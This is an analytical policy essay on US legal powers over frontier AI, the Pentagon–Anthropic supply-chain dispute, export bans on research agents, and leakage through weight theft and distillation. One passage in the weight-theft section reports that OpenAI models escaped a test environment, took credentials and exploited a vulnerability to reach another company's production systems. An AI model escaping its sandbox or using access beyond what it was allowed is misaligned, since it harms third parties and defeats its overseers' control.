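Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, or if someone produces it for the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as weapons or intelligence methods, and its release must be likely to damage national security. The order can therefore cover work in a state laboratory or under a defence contract, but not research that a company pays for and carries out itself, which may be why the NSA had to ask companies to pause their cryptography work. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national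 security.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private research only through the patent system. Defence agencies can inspect patent applications, and if they think publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can claim compensation but faces up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. In 1978 officials imposed an order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew it within months after protests. AI developers can avoid the Act by not applying for patents, and they usually protect their training methods and weights as trade secrets instead.

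The Atomic Energy Act treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without an official having to classify it first. This "Restricted Data" covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. If a company's AI research agent worked out an unpublished bomb design, the result could be Restricted Data even if nobody at the company had a clearance.

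The courts have never fully decided whether this automatic secrecy is constitutional for private work. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had compiled largely from public sources. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

Congress could try to write a similar law for AI research. When it created automatic secrecy in 1946, most of the important knowledge had come from a secret government project, but the basic methods of modern AI are in textbooks and thousands of published papers, and people all over the world use them. A definition of restricted research broad enough to cover the next important discovery would also cover much of computer science, while a narrow one might miss that discovery. A law against publishing ordinary research would also face a serious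 First Amendment challenge.

**Compulsory orders.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, but can control the civilian market for a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence. Officials could use these powers to direct chips or cloud capacity to an AI project. They could also use the Act to demand information, as President Biden did in 2023 when he made developers report large training runs.

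It is much less clear whether the government could use the Act to obtain a model on new terms. Under Commerce Department regulations, a supplier can normally refuse a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier doesn't provide. A company could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model retrained to remove its safeguards is a new product. The government could reply that its power to allocate services is broader than its power to place orders, and that Commerce can override some refusals. No court has decided how these rules apply to AI.

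The Act also gives the president no general power to take over a company. Its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and Congress must periodically renew most of its remaining powers. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Full nationalisation would therefore almost certainly need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to fairly compensate the owners of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

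### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the US government's largest civilian AI research programme, resembles a shared laboratory more than a secret project. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, to connect their supercomputers and scientific data, train models for science, and build agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the aim as building the world's most powerful scientific platform.

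The department had chosen 297 projects by the end of the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The last group, in October 2026, included 12 larger "Phase II" projects. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, puts these Phase II awards at $159 million. That is about $13 million per project, which is substantial for a team of scientists but far too little to train a leading general model.

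Private companies provide much of the Genesis Mission's technology. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the programme's consortium. This is about 15 times the value of the new Phase II awards, though companies may be counting their own products at full price. These credits give access to models or chips without requiring developers to hand over their weights.

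The national laboratories do both open science and nuclear weapons research, so the executive order required the platform to follow classification and cybersecurity rules and directed the department to set procedures for vetting users. It also called for policies on who owns discoveries from AI-directed experiments. These rules let scientists publish some of the work while other parts stay secret. In this respect, Genesis is an example of the contract model, with the state as organiser and customer.

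The Genesis Mission's effect on the rest of American science is disputed. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the programme, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Gil also described a longer-term plan for an "Internet of Science". If achieved, this could give many American researchers access to strong research agents, which is nearly the opposite of what a classified project would do.

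### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has come closer to compelling an AI company to cooperate. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to remove all limits on military use of Claude and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

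On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that language. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label meant for suppliers whose products might let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems. He also said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without its restrictions on use. The district court treated it as undisputed that he made both threats.

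The two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic might sabotage the military and the other that it is an essential supplier. The Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude, so the Defense Production Act would have suited its aim better. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were contractual, so officials could have asked for the same model under a different contract, without retraining. Their legal position would have been stronger than if they had demanded a new model, but Anthropic could still have argued that the limits were part of its normal terms.

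Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth chose the label. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

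Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The California court dealt with section 3252, a procurement law, and the wider bans. On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising its policies, had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and had no reasonable basis for the label. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery. It had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after labelling it a danger, and was discussing how to use the company's Mythos model in sensitive work.

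The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the judges refused to suspend the label while they considered the case. They weighed financial harm to one company against interference with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness" and said operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

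On 25 September the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a national security risk. Earlier reports that a judge had struck down the blacklist in August are therefore correct but incomplete. The California judgment struck down the broad measures, but the Washington ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them.

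Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but they disagreed on whether it may call a supplier a security risk for insisting on terms the Pentagon dislikes. The California court's view is more convincing on the facts it describes, since the military had worked with the same two limits for months, had found no supply-chain risk before March, and could have ended the contract instead. The practical argument for the appeals court's approach is that judges are poorly placed to decide how much a military should depend on software whose maker objects to some of its missions.

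CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The supply-chain-risk label can't make an AI developer hand over a model, but the prospect of losing military customers may persuade the developer to accept terms that officials could not legally impose. This tactic failed with Anthropic, but the Pentagon may seldom need to use it, since Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

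On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

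## The security case for and against selling research agents abroad

Somebody has to decide which foreign customers may use the leading laboratories' research agents, whether private companies or the state run those laboratories. The main argument against selling is that it shortens the seller's lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of a rival's. Buyers may also use the agents for dangerous purposes, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. But governments also have security reasons to allow sales. Foreign customers help pay for the next model and come to depend on the country that supplies them, and allies need strong AI for their own defence.

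### How a sale could shorten the lead

A research agent speeds up its buyer's research. Faster research leads to better tools, including better agents, so the gain compounds. If the buyer is a rival country's AI company or armed forces, or shares its results with them, each sale helps the rival catch up.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, argued in a June 2026 interview with Schneider that Chinese AI laboratories use American models to speed up their research, just as American laboratories use their own. He would therefore restrict access for Chinese companies wherever they operate, under a rule narrow enough that developers could keep offering their models to everyone else. McGuire was talking about AI models in general, but his argument is stronger for research agents because they can take over some of a researcher's work.

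McGuire values the lead partly for the time it gives officials. Rules for AI are hard to write, and some early ones will be mistakes that slow American companies down. A country that is far ahead can make such mistakes without losing its lead, but one that is barely ahead has to improvise, as he thinks Washington did in June. He also expects a larger lead to matter more in a year than it does now, because the models will be more powerful.

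The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that progress could compound, with decades of it happening in years, if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier. It describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon triple in pace, with six years' worth happening in two. Their estimate rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

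The argument depends heavily on who the buyer is. It is strong when the buyer is a Chinese AI laboratory, which would use the agent to build competing models. It is weaker for a Chinese car maker that wants better batteries, and weaker still for a Brazilian hospital, whose research does nothing for China's AI industry unless someone at the hospital resells the access. The argument therefore supports refusing particular customers, but offers little reason for an order like Lutnick's, which covered every foreigner.

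### What a ban on sales would gain

An invented example shows how to estimate the benefit of a ban. Suppose that a rival is six months behind, and that agents make research in the home country 1.5 times as fast as normal. In a year, the home country makes 18 months' worth of normal progress. The rival's progress depends on which agents it can use:

| Agents the rival uses | Rival's research speed | Lead after a year |
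|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6 + 18 − 12 = 12 months |
| Freely available ones | 1.25 | 6 + 18 − 15 = 9 months |
| Ones bought from the home country | 1.3 | 6 + 18 − 15.6 = 8.4 months |

If the rival had no other agents, a ban would leave it 12 months behind instead of 8.4, a gain of 3.6 months. But if it can get most of the same speed-up from models that anyone can download, a ban would leave it nine months behind, a gain of only 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

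The size of the original lead and the home country's speed are the same with or without the ban, so they cancel out:

gain from a one-year ban = 12 × (rival's speed with bought agents − rival's speed with the best alternative)

The benefit of a ban therefore depends mostly on how much better the agents for sale are than those the rival can get elsewhere. In the example, this advantage falls from 0.3 to 0.05 once the rival can download free models, which removes five-sixths of the ban's benefit. Even a ban on agents that speed up research enormously could achieve almost nothing if the free ones were nearly as good.

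The home country's speed does matter if the ban changes it. If lost sales leave the home laboratories with less money for chips, and their speed falls from 1.5 to 1.45, they make 0.6 months less progress in the year, which cancels the whole gain from the ban. Refusing a few rival laboratories would probably slow the home laboratories much less, but refusing all foreign customers could slow them far more.

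A ban could also become more valuable as agents improve. If a later generation of agents tripled the speed of the rival's research, and the best free ones only doubled it, a one-year ban would gain 12 × (3 − 2) = 12 months. Someone could therefore reasonably oppose a ban today and support one in two years, depending on how closely open-weight models follow closed ones.

### How much agents speed up AI research

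*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers saw AI companies' internal use of AI as a sign that full automation of their research was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

Both sides can find support in what Google has published since. In October, the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) said that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives some of the figures: AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, and the share of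 code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 per cent in April to 91 per cent in September, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

AI can write most of the code without making research much faster overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing code takes a fifth of a project's time and an agent does it ten times as fast. The project then takes:

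0.8 + (0.2 ÷ 10) = 0.82 of the original time

That makes research about 1.22 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82). Even instant coding would make it only 1.25 times as fast, because the other four-fifths of the work would take as long as before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, unclear goals also slow real research, as does the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm produced a better model.

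On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The apparent contradiction with the October report is partly a matter of definition. The News International uses the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, which is much less than a model building its successor alone. Google also launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but more computing power could explain some of that pace, since its parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year.

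The October finding is better evidence because it came from an assessment of the whole research process, while Kavukcuoglu's statement came from an interview. A company has reasons to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in an interview, so neither statement can replace an independent measurement. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing progress too recent for the report to include.

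It has become difficult to measure independently how much AI tools speed up work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier found in a controlled trial, using data from February to June 2025, that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 per cent. In August 2025 it began a new trial with more developers and the latest tools, but it concluded the following February that the data were unreliable because many more developers were refusing to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably those who benefit most, so the new trial is likely to understate the speed-up. The earlier result is now too old to be much of a guide to current agents, and both trials covered only programming, which is one part of AI research.

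*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies from July and finds preliminary evidence that agents could not yet carry out such research on their own. Open-ended problems lack an easy way to check the answer, unlike a coding task with a test. The paper acknowledges that AI might speed up research without being able to do all of it. This matters for sales because a rival laboratory has its own scientists and only needs an agent that makes them faster. Developers have released considerably stronger models since July.

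Evidence that the gains compound would have to meet stricter conditions. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) sets four for its experiments on agents that produce improved versions of themselves. A single run must yield several improvements, since one could be luck. Every version must get the same evaluation budget, so that a gain reflects a better method rather than more computing power. The improvements must carry over to tasks that were not used to select them, and the resulting agents must be tested against a strong human-built competitor. The share of code that AI writes at Google meets none of these conditions.

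The example's home speed of 1.5 may therefore be too high for late 2026, although the evidence is poor and the true figure is probably rising. How much a rival laboratory gains from a bought agent over a free one matters more to a sales ban, but none of these studies measures that, and McGuire gave no figures for it.

### Dangers that do not depend on the lead

A country or criminal group that is years behind in AI can still do serious harm with an agent it has bought. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests in which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had public models attack a simulated company network. Over 18 months, the best models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and by March 2026 a full attempt cost about £65. A thousand attempts would cost £65,000, much less than a team of skilled hackers. None of the models finished the attack, and their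 activity was fairly easy to detect.

By July, the strongest closed models could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. In a joint British and American evaluation, they succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found this harder.

The published evidence on biological weapons is older. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a study by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. The study compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. The AI users did better but were still quite ineffective, and the benefit varied between scientific fields. The study tested knowledge, not laboratory skill, and used 2025 models that are far weaker than today's.

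These dangers are a reason to control who uses an agent and for what, but not a particular reason to refuse foreign customers. A criminal in Ohio can do as much harm with the same product as one in Romania. Safeguards, identity checks and monitoring can reduce the risk from both, while a ban on foreign sales does nothing about the one in Ohio. Hostile governments are different, because they have the money and skill to get around a provider's checks and may want the agent for their armed forces.

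Buying an agent that is only slightly better than a free one may bring a rival laboratory forward by a few weeks, but the same slight improvement could turn a failed attempt at a weapon into a successful one. Officials therefore have more reason to restrict an agent's most dangerous abilities than the small average gain would suggest.

### When an agent's answer is controlled technology

Some of an agent's answers might need a licence even where access to the agent does not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this follows from existing law. Besides the EAR, the United States has the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), under which the State Department controls weapons and information about them. Both sets of rules define controlled information by its content, so a design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether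 an engineer or a model produces it.

The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on ITAR, the US arms export rules, to test whether public models could produce controlled information. It asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of weapons and other defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. Nobody built the items to check whether the designs worked, so the test doesn't show whether the answers would help an enemy.

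Export law does not control public information, and many of a model's answers only repeat it. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published, and giving an answer to one customer does not publish it. Research agents are especially likely to produce such unpublished information, because customers use them to find things that are not already in textbooks.

If an engineer in India asks an American company's AI agent how jet engines work, the answer comes from published sources and needs no export licence. If the engineer then has the agent spend a week designing a cooling system for a fighter's turbine blades, the result may be controlled technical data, even though nobody at the company has seen it.

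Just Security considers the company the exporter in such a case, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company might be liable even if the customer tricked the model. Neither Commerce nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on this. A company could argue that an agent is only a more capable design tool, and that the customer who directs the work is responsible for the result. That argument is reasonable for a program that carries out the customer's own calculations, but weaker for an agent that receives a goal and works out the technical content itself.

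Complying with the current rules would be very difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the decision also depends on who receives it. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. A model cannot reliably check any of this, and blocking every subject that export law touches would make it useless for much of engineering.

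The same problem arises inside AI companies, where foreign employees may use unreleased models that are stronger and have fewer safeguards than the public ones. In this case, the companies can adopt the technology control plans that universities and defence contractors use. These plans include staff screening, training, audits and, for an AI company, detailed logs of model use.

For public models, the article recommends that officials focus on the most sensitive technologies and consider what foreign models can already produce. This would let companies keep selling agents while they worked on blocking the most dangerous answers. It would also have a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's June order, since a new weapon design fits the definition of controlled information much better than ordinary use of a model does.

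### Limits that companies set themselves

Some American developers already refuse certain customers without being told to. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell its products, such as China. It gave both of the main security reasons, which are that such customers might have to help Chinese intelligence services and that they could use its models to advance their own AI development, including through distillation.

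This rule is close to the targeted restriction McGuire wants from the government. It depends on who owns the business, not on each user's nationality, so Anthropic can apply it when a company opens an account. If Lutnick's order had worked the same way, a Canadian employee of an American company would not have lost access.

The weakness of a voluntary ban is that a competitor may take the business. In a statement that Clark reproduces, people from the AI industry describe intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They were writing about the pace of research, but the same pressure discourages a company from giving up paying customers. A ban by one developer also gains very little time if the rival can buy a similar, perhaps equally good, agent from another developer.

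Customers' identities are also hard to check. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Anthropic's agent in 2025 had ordinary commercial accounts. Nine months after Anthropic announced this, McGuire was still describing Chinese laboratories as users of American models, though he did not name the developers or say how the laboratories got access. A legal ban would stop competitors from making sales that one developer refuses, but it would not stop buyers from hiding who they are.

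### What the seller gains

Foreign revenue helps pay for the seller's own research. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, according to estimates that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. They also note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and depend on investors' confidence because they borrow and invest far more than they earn. McGuire made a related point about the roughly $700 billion that large cloud companies were spending on equipment. If investors thought the government might stop a developer from selling its best model, they would have less reason to fund the next one.

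This argument is strong against broad bans but weak against refusing to sell to rival laboratories, because they are a small part of the world market. A government that wants to protect its lead should therefore be much more reluctant to give up customers in India or Germany than a few AI companies in China. The market-share argument supports the same conclusion, since customers who lose an American supplier may choose a Chinese one.

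Sales can also give the seller's government influence. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who showed how states at the centre of a network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through it. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of a partnership that included a planned five-gigawatt AI campus. That deal depended mainly on chips, but access to research agents could serve the same purpose and might work better, because a supplier can switch off remote access but can't easily take back chips.

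However, the influence a country gains from being able to cut off a service tends to weaken with use. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems. The best research agents are harder to replace than satellites, but a customer who needs only a good agent already has alternatives that cost much less than a satellite network.

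A provider can also watch for misuse when customers use an agent on its computers. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the hackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have seen their requests. Refusing all Chinese customers could push some of them towards models that nobody monitors. However, the hackers had broken into a few targets before Anthropic detected them, and most of what is known about the case comes from Anthropic's own report. Monitoring also helps more against a hacker, whose behaviour looks suspicious, than against a rival laboratory that uses the agent much as any other software company would.

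Finally, allies need strong models to defend themselves. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The discovery let the developers fix the flaw before anyone exploited it. Hospitals and power companies abroad face the same kind of attack and could use such a tool. Attackers can often get strong AI through disguised accounts or open weights, so a country that loses legitimate access may have to defend itself with weaker models than its enemies use. Selling to allied defenders also does little to shorten the lead, since few of them are building rival models.

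### What the June cut-off taught allies

Before June 2026, most governments would have treated the loss of an AI model as a supplier's problem, like a cloud outage. Lutnick's order showed that the American government could take away a leading model within hours. Customers who reached Anthropic's models through other companies' cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, and businesses that had built Fable 5 into their work had to stop mid-task. Few had contracts that gave them a remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

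Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should plan for another cut-off. They recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. A country should store the reserve model's weights itself and have enough computers to run them, because a foreign government could also block a hosted service. In July, Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, so American officials could influence both an ally's main supply and its fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski write about cyber security and AI models in general, but a university or drug company that relied on a foreign research agent would face the same risk.

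McGuire agrees that allies should be nervous but doubts they have a good alternative. He expects tiered access, with the American government and leading American companies getting new models first, then other companies, and then perhaps close allies. Countries already accept such tiers for advanced weapons, and he thinks even second-tier access to American AI will be much better than joining a Chinese system.

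He is probably right that few allies will give up American models altogether, but they could weaken American influence just by using them less. A bank in Paris could keep an American agent for its hardest problems and move its routine work to an open-weight model in its own data centre. The American supplier would lose revenue and would no longer see most of the bank's requests, and the bank would worry less about being cut off. Many small decisions like this could hurt the United States more than a few allies abandoning American models entirely.

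The June order may not have changed allied policy permanently, because it is a single case and Anthropic restored Fable 5 within three weeks. Washington could reduce the damage by making commitments in advance. Woodward and Rogoyski propose publishing the criteria for restrictions and preserving access for allies' cyber security agencies, infrastructure operators and cyberattack response teams, even when the public loses it. Officials improvised something similar on 26 June, but only for approved American organisations, which they let use Mythos 5 again.

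### What a middle power can build for itself

A country without a leading AI company cannot realistically train models as good as the best American ones. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual scale for such work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running the most advanced models. A newcomer would also need experienced researchers, who are scarce, and would have to spend more every year.

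Matching an older model is much easier. By one estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a leading training run costs $1 billion today, then in two years, after three halvings, the same performance would cost:

$1 billion × (1/2)³ = $125 million

Cheaper chips would lower the cost further, so a middle power could afford to stay about two years behind the frontier if it could find the staff. Models that old might be enough for many research tasks and for routine cyber defence, such as sorting through security logs, but they would not be enough against attackers who use the newest models.

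Most countries would do better to run and adapt models that others have trained. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run capable models for its government and essential services on its own computers for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and a team that can test foreign models costs tens of millions a year. The computers are the largest expense, since Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, more than three times the number needed just to hold its weights.

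Britain has followed this approach. Its government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain also has an experienced AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before the June order. British users still lost access to Fable 5, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure has to be addressed mainly through diplomacy.

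## How capability gets past the controls

How much a government gains by refusing a sale depends on the buyer's alternatives. A foreign laboratory that cannot buy an American model can still try to steal its weights, train a model on its answers, hire people who know how it works, or download an open-weight model that is nearly as good, which is legal and free for anyone.

### Stolen weights

No government or company has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a leading closed model. The known leaks were smaller and came from people with legitimate access to the weights. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence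 of good security, because a spy service would keep its copy secret.

In 2024 the research institute RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave the industry a common scale of five security levels. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | What that attacker might spend on one operation |
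|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Several days of one person's work and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Several weeks of one person's work and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Several months' work by ten experts and up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state service on a standard operation | A year's work by 100 people and up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the best state services on a top-priority operation | Years of work by 1,000 people and up to $1 billion |

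RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025 were meant to stop most criminals and other non-state attackers, but not states that specifically target the company, so they correspond to level 3 at best. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and level 4 for one that can automate it. These levels are targets, and no public audit from 2026 places a leading laboratory at level 4. An export licence requirement does not prevent theft, so any major intelligence service could probably steal a closed model's weights protected at level 3 if it made this a priority.

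RAND measured attackers by their staff and money, and AI agents reduce the need for both. A company that was at level 3 in 2024 may therefore no longer meet that level, even if its security hasn't changed. A company's own agents are a further risk. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in July 2026, escaped a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor isolation, which a laboratory can fix, rather than a model that had "gone rogue".

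Hardware could make a model's weights harder to copy. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which security work mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth. It keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so even someone who runs the data centre can't read them. A tamper-proof module built to hold model weights came eighth. Neither was among the six areas the experts considered most cost-effective, which suggests they expect the hardware to be expensive.

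Sealed hardware would not protect model weights perfectly. In 2025 academic researchers used cheap equipment to defeat the protected areas of several commercial processors, though they needed physical access to the machines. Sealed hardware also suits a finished model better than one in training, because researchers have to keep changing the weights and inspecting the results. Even if it kept the weights secure, a foreign rival could still learn from the model's answers.

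### Copying through answers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In the same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to copy Gemini's reasoning, and OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, reports that by October three American security agencies had also taken action and OpenAI had released its first public report on countering distillation.

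These numbers are small beside the data that goes into a whole model. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would contain:

(1.6 × 10⁷) × (2 × 10³) = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens

That is about a thousandth of a 30-trillion-token training set. But developers use much smaller, carefully chosen sets in the later stages of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it reported that about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, had made several smaller models much better at mathematics. By that standard, MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected enough to improve a model substantially, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look modest. However, a few thousand well-chosen questions may improve a model more than a million routine ones.

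Moonshot denies that distillation explains its success and attributes Kimi K3's improvement to its own architecture. 佘 lists four technical innovations that the company could not have copied from another model's answers. These are good evidence against the claim that Chinese laboratories only imitate, but a developer can design a new architecture and still train it partly on a rival's answers.

佘 also points out that Chinese laboratories released no flagship models for more than two months after American developers strengthened their defences. Some observers concluded that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that it was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out on 4 November, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. Moonshot may have used answers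 collected earlier, or the new defences may not have worked well. Even so, the smaller gap is evidence against the view that Chinese laboratories would fall far behind without distillation.

Providers can check customers' identities, look for accounts that act together, and show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Honest customers then face more intrusive checks and see less of how the model reached its answer. Nobody outside the companies can verify how well the defences work. The published figures come from developers who compete with the laboratories they accuse, and the figures leave out whatever the developers failed to detect.

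### People and published ideas

The clearest criminal case involves know-how about computing infrastructure. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while secretly working with Chinese companies. A rival could use this material to train models more efficiently for years, whereas stolen weights soon go out of date.

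Most movement of people is legal, and there is less of it than people worried about foreign staff might think. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers in 2025. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Deemed-export rules could have affected only that quarter, and only if what they learned was controlled and unpublished. The study doesn't show how much the researchers in that quarter contributed, which could be far more than their number suggests.

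Ideas also spread without anyone changing jobs. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier when it came out, and DeepSeek published the method. Its staff may have worked it out from published research, learned from o1's answers, or been encouraged by knowing that the approach worked. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations apply. Publication also let American laboratories use DeepSeek's ideas.

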